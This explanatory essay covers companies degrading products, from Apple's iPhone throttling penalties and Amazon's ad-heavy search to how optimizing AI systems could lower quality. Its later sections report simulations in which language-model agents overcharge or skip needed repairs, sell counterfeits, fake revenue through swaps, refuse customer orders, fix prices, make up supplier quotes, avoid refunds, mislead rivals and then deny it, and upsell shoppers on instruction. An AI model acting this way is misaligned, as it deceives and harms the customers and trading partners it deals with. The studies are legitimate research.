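Apple answered that these programmes simply attracted customers with new models, and that there was no direct evidence of a plan to make old ones obsolete. The documents show that Apple had a motive, but they concern trade-ins and carrier offers, and nobody in them proposes slowing one phone to sell another.

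Apple's repair records are also suggestive. Until October 2017, when owners of an iPhone 6s or 6s Plus paid for an out-of-warranty repair to fix a battery problem, Apple replaced only the battery in fewer than half of cases and the whole phone in the rest. After the December announcement, it replaced only the battery in about 95 percent of cases. Apple attributed the increase to the discount, which it announced at the same time as the explanation, so the figures can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of telling people the cause. The proportion had also started to rise during the autumn, and the records don't include people who bought a new phone without asking for a repair.

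There is better evidence that cheap batteries reduced sales of new phones. In a letter to investors in January 2019, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, listed the discounted battery replacements among the reasons fewer customers than expected had upgraded. This supports the idea that Apple sold more phones while owners did not know about the cheaper fix, but it does not show that Apple kept quiet for that purpose.

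A simpler explanation for the silence is that Apple did not want to admit to a battery problem or pay to fix it. Arizona's allegations partly fit this explanation. According to the Arizona Attorney General's *Arizona will receive more than $5 million in settlement*, Apple concealed the problem instead of disclosing it or replacing the batteries. The attorneys general also alleged that Apple profited by selling additional iPhones to people whose phones it had slowed. On the available evidence, Apple seems more likely to have hidden the problem to avoid embarrassment and expense than to wear out customers' patience, but nobody has ruled out a mixture of the two.

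### What the penalties established

Whether Apple told its customers is the least disputed of the four questions, and most of the penalties concern it. In France, a complaint from the association Halt Planned Obsolescence led to an investigation in January 2018. Two years later, Apple agreed to pay a €25 million fine for failing to tell users that updates could slow their phones, according to DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020). MacRumors' *Apple Fined 25 Million Euros in France for Slowing Down Older iPhones* (2020) quotes the French consumer agency's statement, which describes the payment as a criminal settlement that the Paris prosecutor agreed to. Apple was not fined for planned obsolescence, which was already a separate offence in France.

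AGCM went further and fined Apple 5 million euros for pressing customers to install the updates without giving them adequate information or a way to restore their phones. It fined Apple another 5 million for failing to explain how batteries wear out and how to look after them. It concluded that the updates had sped up the replacement of older phones. This finding concerns the updates' effect and does not depend on whether Apple slowed the phones for that reason.

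AGCM fined Samsung 5 million euros in a parallel case. Samsung had pressed Note 4 owners to install software designed for a newer phone without telling them that it could cause serious malfunctions. It then charged high prices for repairs outside the warranty. Customers faced a similar choice between an expensive repair and a new phone, although the software had no hidden speed limit.

An administrative court in Lazio upheld the Apple decision in May 2020. *Il caso Apple e Samsung* (Cappai, 2020) explains that the court considered Apple's detailed technical defence irrelevant. The court focused on the fact that the problems had occurred, customers had complained, and Apple had not dealt with the complaints properly. Under that approach, a good engineering reason does not excuse a company for failing to inform its customers.

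California and 33 other states settled with Apple for $113 million in November 2020, without a trial. In *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (California Attorney General, 2020), the state alleged that Apple had presented the update as an improvement in power management when it actually reduced performance. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Apple $310 Million iPhone Battery Deal Gets Judge's Nod Again* (2023) reports that a federal judge approved a settlement of consumers' separate claims for a second time in February 2023, after an appeals court had ordered another review.

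The Arizona Superior Court's *Consent Judgment* (2020), which records that state's part of the settlement, required Apple to keep customers informed for three years. Apple had to explain on its website how it manages performance, tell users if an update materially changed the effect, show the battery's condition in the phone's settings, and train its staff to pass on this information. The judgment does not forbid Apple to slow a phone, but under its terms it does not count as approval of Apple's conduct either.

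It is still partly unclear who gained. Owners whose phones stopped switching off benefited from the update, while those who replaced a phone when they needed only a new battery lost money. Apple told AGCM that it made nothing from the update because it was free. That doesn't count any extra phones Apple sold as a result, but no regulator or court has published an estimate of those sales.

### Google's study of worse search results

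A company can study how lower quality would affect its revenue without selling a worse product. Google did this in 2020, and the study later became evidence in the United States government's antitrust case against it. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in his August 2024 ruling that, according to the study, Google would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. He took this as a sign of monopoly power. A monopolist can raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers.

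The ruling establishes that Google studied the question and what it found, but the study alone does not show that Google lowered its quality to influence users, that users missed out on better results, or that Google wanted them to. A company might want this sort of estimate for an innocent reason, such as deciding how much to spend on improving its results. Mehta also found that many people regarded Google as the best general search engine in the United States. If Google did not deliberately reduce its quality, it had no such reduction to disclose.

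In one way, the result is evidence against steering, because users who stay with Google however poor its results become are not changing their choice of search engine. But their loyalty could make a different kind of steering less risky. A search company that made its unpaid results less useful so that people clicked on more advertisements would normally risk losing some users to a rival. Google's study suggests that this risk was small for Google.

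### Amazon's irrelevant advertisements

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states filed an antitrust suit against Amazon. They alleged, among other things, that Amazon had made its search results worse by filling them with advertisements that had little to do with what shoppers were looking for. Amazon staff called these advertisements "defects". According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because the advertising brought in more money than Amazon lost by making shopping worse.

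If that is accurate, Amazon could have shown more relevant results without spending more to produce them, though it would have given up advertising income. Amazon labels advertisements as sponsored, so shoppers can usually tell that someone has paid for a result. But they can't tell from the label that Amazon has lowered its standard for relevance, or that a better match may be further down the page.

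Amazon may have wanted the weaker results to push shoppers towards advertisers' products, or it may just have tolerated them as a side effect of selling more advertising. These motives are difficult to separate because Amazon generally charges for these advertisements by the click, so its income from them depends on changing what shoppers look at.

The FTC also argues that sellers have to buy advertising so that shoppers can find their products. If so, worse search results steer sellers as well as shoppers, and Amazon gains from both. A seller with the most relevant product may end up paying for a position it would otherwise have had for free.

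Amazon denies breaking the law. When the FTC sued, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the challenged practices had given customers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. This defends Amazon's business as a whole, and all of it could be true even if the search results had become worse.

Bezos's alleged instruction would be stronger evidence of motive than anything AGCM found about Apple, because it directly compared harm to shoppers with advertising income. But it is only an allegation, and the surrounding documents may change its meaning. In 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's federal claims to proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

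## How an optimizing system could come to lower quality

If the FTC's allegation is right, somebody at Amazon compared the harm to shoppers with the income from advertising and chose the income. A program that tunes a product to earn more could reach the same result without anyone making that comparison. This would happen if five things were true together:

1. The system controls some part of the product's quality.
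2. Lowering that quality raises the system's score.
3. The score leaves out what users lose.
4. The system's search finds the worse setting.
5. Nobody stops it.

Many systems fail at least one of these conditions. For example, a program that picks headlines cannot make a website slower, even if a slower site would bring in more money.

### A delay that pays

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. A chat service has a million users. Two percent pay 20 a month for a faster version, and each of the others brings in 0.10 a month from advertising. The owner sets an optimizer to raise monthly revenue. Among many other changes, the optimizer tries a five-second pause before each reply to a free user. The pause saves the owner nothing. It raises the share of users who pay to 2.6 percent and drives 3 percent of users away.

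| | No pause | With pause |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | 980,000 | 944,000 |
| Subscribers | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| Users who leave | 0 | 30,000 |
| Revenue from free users | 98,000 | 94,400 |
| Revenue from subscribers | 400,000 | 520,000 |
| Total revenue | 498,000 | 614,400 |
| Loss to remaining free users | 0 | 188,800 |
| Revenue minus that loss | 498,000 | 425,600 |

Revenue rises by 116,400, or about 23 percent, so the optimizer keeps the pause. If waiting makes the service worth 0.20 a month less to each remaining free user, as assumed in the table, those users together lose 188,800, which is more than the owner gains. The optimizer would drop the pause if its objective subtracted this loss, or even about 62 percent of it, from revenue.

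The full loss is larger. The 30,000 people who left no longer have a service they were content to use. The 6,000 new subscribers are probably worse off too, because they could have bought the faster version before and had decided it wasn't worth 20.

The pause raises revenue because a subscriber brings in 200 times as much as a free user, so the owner still gains when five users leave for each extra subscriber. Even if every remaining free user left, the subscribers would bring in 520,000, still more than the original 498,000. That surplus might not last, because future subscribers come from the free users. If 5 percent of subscribers cancelled each month and nobody replaced them, revenue would fall to 494,000 after one month.

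### What the system controls

Several companies have recently given AI agents much more control than a headline-picking program has. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini models that propose changes to the system that ranks videos on YouTube. One agent can rewrite the reward, the formula that defines a good recommendation. Another decides which proposals to try on live users and when to end an unpromising experiment. YouTube launched several of the resulting changes.

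In *CORAL* (2026), a language model works in a continuous loop, reading a recommender's operating signals, changing its live settings and measuring the effect. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent wrote strategies that ran on 10 percent of a service's real traffic, alongside a control group of the same size. These papers show that agents now control things users would recognise as quality, such as which videos appear first, though neither describes an agent that set out to make a product worse.

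A product's owner can limit which parts of it an agent can change. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents that work on the recommender in a gaming app run by the Chinese company NetEase. Each task comes with a list of the code that the agents may edit. Such a limit would stop agents from slowing the app down, for example, but an agent that is supposed to improve recommendations must be able to change them, so it could also make them worse.

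### When worse quality scores higher

An optimizing system can sometimes gain by making a product worse, although better products usually sell better. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more relevant next to the bad results.

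Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug was a success by those measures. Kohavi and colleagues write that if short-term figures like these were a good guide to long-term goals, "we would intentionally degrade quality". They compare the gain to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

Customers can leave a worse product only if they have an alternative. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary of the antitrust ruling, the court considered Google's admission that it changed its products without worrying about losing users. Ryan Moulton, a search engineer, disputed how the court interpreted Google's study of worse search results. In posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, he wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse,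 and that the judge had apparently mistaken big numbers for small ones. If he is right, even a dominant search engine has a good reason to keep its results useful.

Reputation protects users from lowered quality only when they know who is responsible for it. Someone who waits five seconds for a reply may suspect their own internet connection, or assume that all free services are slow.

The music service Pandora ran a real experiment that resembles the chat example, with advertisements in place of the pause. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million listeners. Pandora split them into nine groups and gave the group with the most advertisements more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. The extra advertisements persuaded some people to subscribe, but for each one who did, three others stopped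 using Pandora. The new subscriptions brought in considerably less than the advertising income lost from people who left or listened less.

In the chat example, the pause is very profitable even though five people leave for each extra subscriber, a worse ratio than Pandora's, because the free users bring in almost no revenue. An optimizer is therefore most likely to gain from damaging a free service when free users are worth little compared with subscribers.

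### What the score leaves out

A score can miss losses that arrive late. In one experiment, Pandora kept its listeners in the same groups for 21 months. According to an abstract for a talk on the experiment, published by the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long test would have suggested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, based on an experiment with more than seven million Pandora users, found that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that stopped measuring after six months would have recorded most of the gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

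Longer tests would help, but they would not always change the answer. Suppose 3 percent of the chat service's users leave during the test, but 9 percent eventually leave. Revenue would still settle at 608,400, far above where it started. Most of the harm in that example falls on people who stay, and revenue does not reflect it.

Companies do use broader scores. Bing made the number of sessions per user a key part of its objective, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. AutoLR rejects any proposal that harms one of a set of protected measures, however well it does on the main score. The instructions for YouTube's agents include similar limits.

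These safeguards prevent only the harms that someone chose to measure, and only when those harms exceed a chosen limit. A rule against driving away more than 5 percent of users would allow the pause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender can improve on a poorly defined reward while user satisfaction falls.

### How the search could find a harmful change

An optimizer can come to lower quality by trying a harmful change by chance and keeping it because it scores well. Most changes don't score well. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas that teams tested improved the measure they targeted. But automated search makes attempts cheap. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,586 completed evaluations over several months, and say that a routine attempt cost 3 to 4 yuan in language-model fees, not counting the cost of training the recommender. A system that tries so many changes is more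 likely to find a harmful one that scores well, although it's also more likely to find good ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe how mistakes can accumulate through what they call the KEEP ratchet. When AutoLR accepts a change, the new version becomes the baseline for later comparisons. If the change scored well only by luck, the error stays in the product, and the record still looks like steady progress.

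The same arrangement could hide a gradual loss of quality. An optimizer might add a tenth of a second to a delay fifty times. In each test, people would compare two versions that feel almost identical, but after all fifty changes the service would be five seconds slower.

### Gains from changing the users

Some ways of lowering quality benefit a system only later. A system that optimizes only the immediate result of each step should not learn them, and engineers sometimes rely on this as a safeguard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the safeguard can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy at predicting clicks by learning to predict them better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

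In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. One earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that counts only the current round should take the extra half point, and simple learning programs nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer program that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up the half point for the later gain, although each learner's own rule still counted only the current round.

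Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which recommendations changed readers' interests and influenced who kept using it. Adding the outer program made the predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests shift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on readers. To try to prevent this, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

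Even a simple optimizer can favor a change that drives users away. Suppose the pause in the chat service drove away 3 percent of users and persuaded nobody to upgrade. Total revenue would fall from 498,000 to 495,000, but revenue per remaining user would rise from 0.498 to 0.510. An optimizer that maximized revenue per user would keep the pause even though it lost the owner money.

YouTube's agents also work in two loops. One agent screens proposals with quick measures, and the other ranks them by business results that take longer to appear. The slower loop helps catch changes that look good at first but do worse later. Krueger's experiments suggest that such a loop could also favour changes that improve business results by altering the audience, though they do not show that this has happened at YouTube.

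*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines a simulated recommender that could gain clicks by showing people articles they did not want. It offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75 percent.

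The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on. In the second half it switched to articles from the user's own side, and the user clicked on them. It didn't do this with centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change.

By rough arithmetic, this could increase total clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing articles would lose about 2.4 expected clicks. If that raised the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40 to 75 percent, the last 15 articles would get about 5 extra clicks. The program would give the user a worse service for a while because of how it changed their later choices.

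Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. They showed that a standard learning method can learn it, but not that real recommenders do. They built the polarizing effect into the simulation, based on studies of social media. They also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. It did about as well, so the program had learned to tamper for very little benefit.

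Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss two attempted remedies. Micah Carroll and colleagues changed the recommender's objective to discourage shifts in preferences, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tried to limit the recommender's ability to find opportunities for manipulation. But people's interests also change on their own, and a recommender that ignored every change would keep serving their old interests. It therefore has to distinguish the changes it caused from those that would have happened without it, a problem Kasirzadeh and Evans consider unsolved.

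### Who could stop it

People still approve many of the changes that agents propose. At NetEase, engineers choose which of AutoLR's candidates to test on live users, and human reviewers decide which to release to everyone. Zhang and colleagues hope to extend automation to both stages eventually. CORAL also works under human supervision, which its developers would like to reduce as its automatic safeguards improve.

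A person's approval does not guarantee that a change preserves quality. Linden (2012) recalled that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' long-term happiness and the company's revenue. Pop-ups are easy to see, so the staff presumably knew what they had approved but lacked evidence that it was a mistake. A reviewer approving one of a thousand changes, knowing only that it raises revenue, would have even less reason to object.

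Microsoft's staff worked out what had happened at Bing, but the 30 percent jump in revenue per user was hard to miss. Each of the five puzzles in their paper took several people weeks or months to explain. A company is unlikely to put that much work into explaining a half-percent gain from a slightly slower page.

### Platforms that know which poor products look good

A platform can also lower the quality people receive by choosing what to offer them, without changing any product. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. A good product is worth 1 and a poor one 0. The user learns that a product is poor only when bad news about it arrives, but some poor products are *glossy* at first, meaning that their attractive features hide the bad news. Examples in an earlier version of the paper,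 *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), include credit cards with apparent short-term benefits and delayed costs.

The user knows that some products are glossy but not which ones. Without AI, the platform doesn't know either, so it offers the product the user thinks is most likely to be good. AI lets the platform identify the glossy products from the behaviour of similar customers. The user doesn't realise this, so they learn nothing from what the platform chooses to offer.

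Suppose the user thinks two products each have a 60 percent chance of being good, and half of all poor products start out glossy. The platform discovers that the first is glossy, and therefore poor, and that the second is not, which raises the second's chance of being good to 75 percent. A helpful adviser would recommend the second product. If gloss lasts long enough, the platform instead offers the first at a price of 0.60. As time passes without bad news, the user becomes more confident and will pay more. If the gloss never wore off, the price would climb towards 0.75 even though the product is worth nothing.

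If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform has a reason to avoid poor products, because users would soon find out. AI then raises both the platform's profit and the users' welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a wider choice of products can hurt users when gloss lasts a long time and users have little idea which products are better, because the platform has more chances to find a glossy product to offer them.

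Users who understood what the platform knew could protect themselves by treating any offer other than the product they rated highest as a warning. The platform would then be unable to exploit its information. The paper leaves open whether people would learn to do this with experience. It also suggests helping new platforms enter the market if they can credibly promise to use data differently, but such a promise only attracts customers who know why it matters.

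Product quality is fixed in this model, so the platform can promote a poor product but cannot make one worse. An optimizer that also designed products could do both. If its score came mainly from early sales, it would score highest with defects that take a long time to show, such as cheap sofa foam that sags after three years.

### Could a system lower quality on purpose?

The optimizer in the chat example had no concept of annoying people. Whether it slowed the service on purpose depends on how intention is defined. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an AI agent's intention in terms of the reasons for its decision, and show how to use this definition to infer the intentions of learning programs and language models from their behaviour. They acknowledge that attributing intentions to AI is contentious and that no theory of intention is universally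 accepted.

The test of motive that worked for Dupuit's roofless carriages also works here. If the pause had not affected upgrades, total revenue would have fallen to 495,000 and the optimizer would not have kept it. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar comparison to define when a recommender exploits user tampering. They ask whether the same learning process would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change people's preferences.

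By this test, annoying free users with a wait is also part of the purpose. People upgrade because they dislike waiting, so a delay nobody minded would bring in no extra revenue. By contrast, a factory whose smoke annoys its neighbours would earn just as much if they didn't mind it.

The test can mislead when a change has more than one benefit. Suppose the service showed an extra advertisement during the pause and earned another 0.01 a month from each free user. The optimizer would then keep the pause even if it had no effect on upgrades, because revenue would rise to 504,500. The simple test would suggest that steering was not the reason, although upgrades would account for about 95 percent of the gain. Evaluators can therefore also ask how much the decision would have changed. Without the effect on upgrades, for instance, the optimizer might have chosen a pause of half a second instead of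 five.

Some people would say that only humans can intend anything, and that a program's "purpose" is just a convenient way to describe its behaviour. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) gives some support to the second claim. It describes a traditional approach in AI that explains an agent's behaviour by ascribing goals to it, separately from the mechanism that produces the behaviour. It also notes that social and legal responsibility relies on treating people as having intentions. These points don't prove that machines cannot have intentions, but they help explain why someone might reserve the word for people, who can be asked to justify what they did.

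The two views lead to much the same answer when an owner tells a system to slow the free service in order to sell subscriptions. The owner intends to steer users, but a system that is only following the instruction would slow the service whether or not anybody upgraded, so getting users to upgrade is the owner's reason and not the system's.

The two accounts differ when the pause is a by-product of the objective. Under the reasons-based account, the optimizer added the pause to increase upgrades, even though no person wanted free users to wait. If only people can intend things, nobody intends the pause until a manager learns why it raises revenue and decides to keep it.

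The hardest case is one where the lower quality comes from the model's own preference. Suppose an assistant answers poorly when good answers would help bring about a result it disfavours, but answers similar questions well when that result is not at stake. Under the reasons-based account, this would be evidence that it was doing worse work on purpose, provided researchers could rule out a difference in difficulty between the questions. Someone who thinks only people have intentions would have to say that nobody meant the answers to be bad, but could still blame the company for training the model carelessly or failing to check its work.

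## What AI agents do when they sell, advise or design

Several research groups have put language models in charge of simulated businesses where cheating earns more than honest trade. Others have studied the advice AI assistants give shoppers and the pages models design for online shops. Nobody designed these experiments to test deliberate degradation, but some come close, and they give some idea of what models do when serving people badly would raise their score.

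### Repairs that customers cannot judge

A *credence good* is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair can't tell whether it needed the new part on the bill, or whether the mechanic fitted one at all. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for credence goods in which four experts competed for four customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both roles.

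Every customer had either a large problem or a small one, both equally likely, and only the experts knew which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and fixed both kinds of problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and fixed only small problems. Customers received 10 if the treatment worked and nothing if it failed, and they paid either way. Customers who stayed away kept 1.6. Each expert announced a price for each treatment, then decided which treatment to give and which price to charge.

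Suppose an expert charges 7 for the expensive treatment and 5 for the cheap one. Treating customers honestly earns the expert a profit of 1 on a large problem and 3 on a small one. Giving everyone the cheap treatment and billing them for the expensive one raises the profit to 5 every time, but a customer with a large problem pays 7 for a repair that fails.

In markets that lasted a single round, GPT-5.1 always planned to cheat in this way, both when the researchers told it to maximize its own payoff and when they gave it no goal. Customers stayed away, so these markets collapsed. The model's experts were mostly honest when told to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximize the combined payoff of expert and customer. Those told to maximize the combined payoff attracted customers, but only by charging so little that they lost money.

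Erlei and Meub also tried a liability rule, under which experts had to fix every problem. All the customers then took part. This is weak evidence of the model's honesty, because the rule removed the option of treating a large problem cheaply. Selfish experts and those without a goal overcharged where they still had a choice. They set both prices at about 8 on average, so a customer kept only 2 of the 10 that a working repair was worth.

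In other markets, the same experts and customers met for 16 rounds. The experts soon cut their prices and most customers came back, but the cheating continued. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment to customers with a large problem. The human results come from a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter with nearly the same rules. "With reputation" means customers could recognize an expert who had treated them before.

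| Experts | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% | 3% |

People also cheated often, but a single sentence in the model's instructions took it from nearly always cheating to hardly ever cheating. Reputation helped less than one might expect, mainly because customers looked at prices and gave little thought to the experts' incentives. When selfish experts were recognizable, the four customers together earned an average of 55 over the whole game, compared with the roughly 102 they could have had by never going to an expert.

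The cheap treatment is a hidden reduction in quality, but it is closer to ordinary skimping than to a damaged good, because it saved the expert 4 each time, whereas IBM saved nothing by slowing its printer. The failed repair also did not push the customer towards a more expensive product.

The experiment's wording may also have encouraged the model to cheat. The instructions called the participants "Player A" and "Player B", told the model to find a strategy for the game, and listed cheating among the legal moves. A model that treats the task as a game might behave differently, and perhaps better, with a real customer who needs a boiler repaired.

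### Sellers who can lie about quality

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's older GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose both the quality of their products and the quality they advertised, and buyers learned the actual quality only after paying. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4.

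Selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earned the seller $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale, and left the buyer $4 worse off. The model was instructed to maximize profit and told that it could advertise any quality, whatever it had made, so it didn't have to come up with the deception itself.

In markets where only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating, about 46 of 357 sales (13 percent) were counterfeit. The buyers bought everything on sale regardless of ratings, so a seller who knew this and cared only about profit would have sold only counterfeits. But the sellers didn't know this, and their instructions warned that some products might not sell. Some sellers may have stayed honest to protect their ratings.

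The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a *warrant*. A seller who advertised high quality could deposit $8, and a buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a counterfeit with a warrant earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. Honest high-quality trade earns $4, which is more than the counterfeit earns if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

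With warrants available, counterfeits fell to 14 of about 462 sales, or 3 percent. Total profits rose by about a third, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled. These are averages of only five runs, and the number of counterfeits varied a lot between them. But according to Lei and colleagues, an earlier experiment with model sellers and human buyers also found that warrants reduced cheating, which makes the result more believable.

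The same researchers tested whether financial trouble made sellers less honest by spreading news of higher platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis through a chat channel between the sellers. Without warrants, sellers made 7 to 10 counterfeit sales per run under each kind of trouble. With warrants, they made none under the higher fees, one under the debt crisis and eight in the price war, where warrants gave almost no protection.

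There were fewer counterfeits under pressure than in the original markets, which had about 46. But the sellers in the original markets had no chat channel, and talking to one another may also have changed the sellers' behavior, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pressure from the effect of chat.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to giving an agent real control over quality, because the sellers decided how good each product would be. Their motive, however, was almost the opposite of IBM's. A counterfeiter needs buyers to overlook poor quality until they have paid, while the seller of a damaged good needs at least some buyers to notice it and dislike it enough to choose the better version. Low quality also halved production costs in this market, so the sellers had an ordinary reason to prefer it.

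### Agents that run companies

Larger simulations give agents more ways to misbehave. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran two coffee farms, two roasting companies and two shops for 90 simulated days. Each agent was told to maximize its company's net income and could negotiate with the others. Eight recent models took turns running one of the roasters. The researchers saw no misconduct, and none of the eight messaged the rival roaster.

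They then ran 30-day simulations in which both roasters were told that their boards would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue, and that profit was irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, although consumers would pay at most about $30. Each company could then report $30,000 in revenue from the swap while having the same amount of coffee as before.

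Whether the swap happened depended on the rival. Swaps took place in all three runs with another copy of GPT-6 Astra, all three with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two of three with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused, although it had the same target.

Companies with a net income target could also raise their reported profit through overpriced swaps if the accounting rules let them value inventory at whatever they had paid for it. In one run, two roasters sold each other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. One of them later turned down orders for roasted coffee from both shops, because filling them would have used up its $12,000 kilogram and turned the paper profit into a loss.

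The swaps became rare when the researchers required companies to revalue their stock at the end. But two copies of GPT-6 Astra found another way to raise their profits. Near the end, they stopped selling specialty coffee to the shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the new valuation rule allowed.

The rejected orders are more relevant to product degradation than the false revenue. The shops went without coffee because supplying it would have lowered the agents' score. Nobody had told the agents to serve the shops badly, and they apparently were not trying to change what the shops bought. An optimizer could harm users in a similar way, as a by-product of its objective, though this case did not involve steering users' choices.

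Sugiura and colleagues found that adding a single sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued their targets by legitimate means, such as selling coffee below cost. The study ran each combination of models three times, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between having a harsh target and having none is clear.

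### Refunds that never came

In Vending-Bench, a test made by the company Andon Labs, AI agents have engaged in misconduct without an explicit threat of replacement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. In a version called the Arena, several agents compete with one another.

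In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents could email one another, and that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor, then undercut it. Claude Opus 5 did best, ending the year with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, and that Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers to get lower prices.

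Claude Opus 5 also treated customers badly, paying them just $8.54 in refunds across six runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says the model ignored complaints that should have led to refunds but didn't falsely promise to pay, as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done. Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, quotes an end-of-year review in which Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" for alleged quality problems among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

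Ignoring complaints lowers the quality of a service and may persuade some customers to give up their claims. But an agent scored on its bank balance would avoid paying refunds even if its silence influenced nobody, so cost explains the behavior well enough, as it does with the cheap repairs.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when competing against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

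One incident looks like covert degradation. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately directed its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Naming a cheaper supplier would have been no harder, so the agent seems to have given worse information to influence what its competitors bought, and then hidden this. But the competitors had good reason to be suspicious and no right to expect help. It would be much more serious if an agent did this to a customer who had asked for advice.

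The July test may not show how models behave outside a game, because the models knew that the business was simulated, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Anthropic's own tests found a lower rate of deception in Claude Opus 5 than in its other recent models. TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust both reassuring and alarming results from simulations.

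### Assistants that recommend dearer products

An adviser can make people spend more without changing the quality of anything on sale. In an experiment described in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Participants could keep whatever they didn't spend, so they had a reason to look for a low price.

The researchers divided shoppers at random into four groups. One used ordinary online search, and two others used the standard versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within their budget. In one conversation about black T-shirts, an assistant asked whether the shopper wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium".

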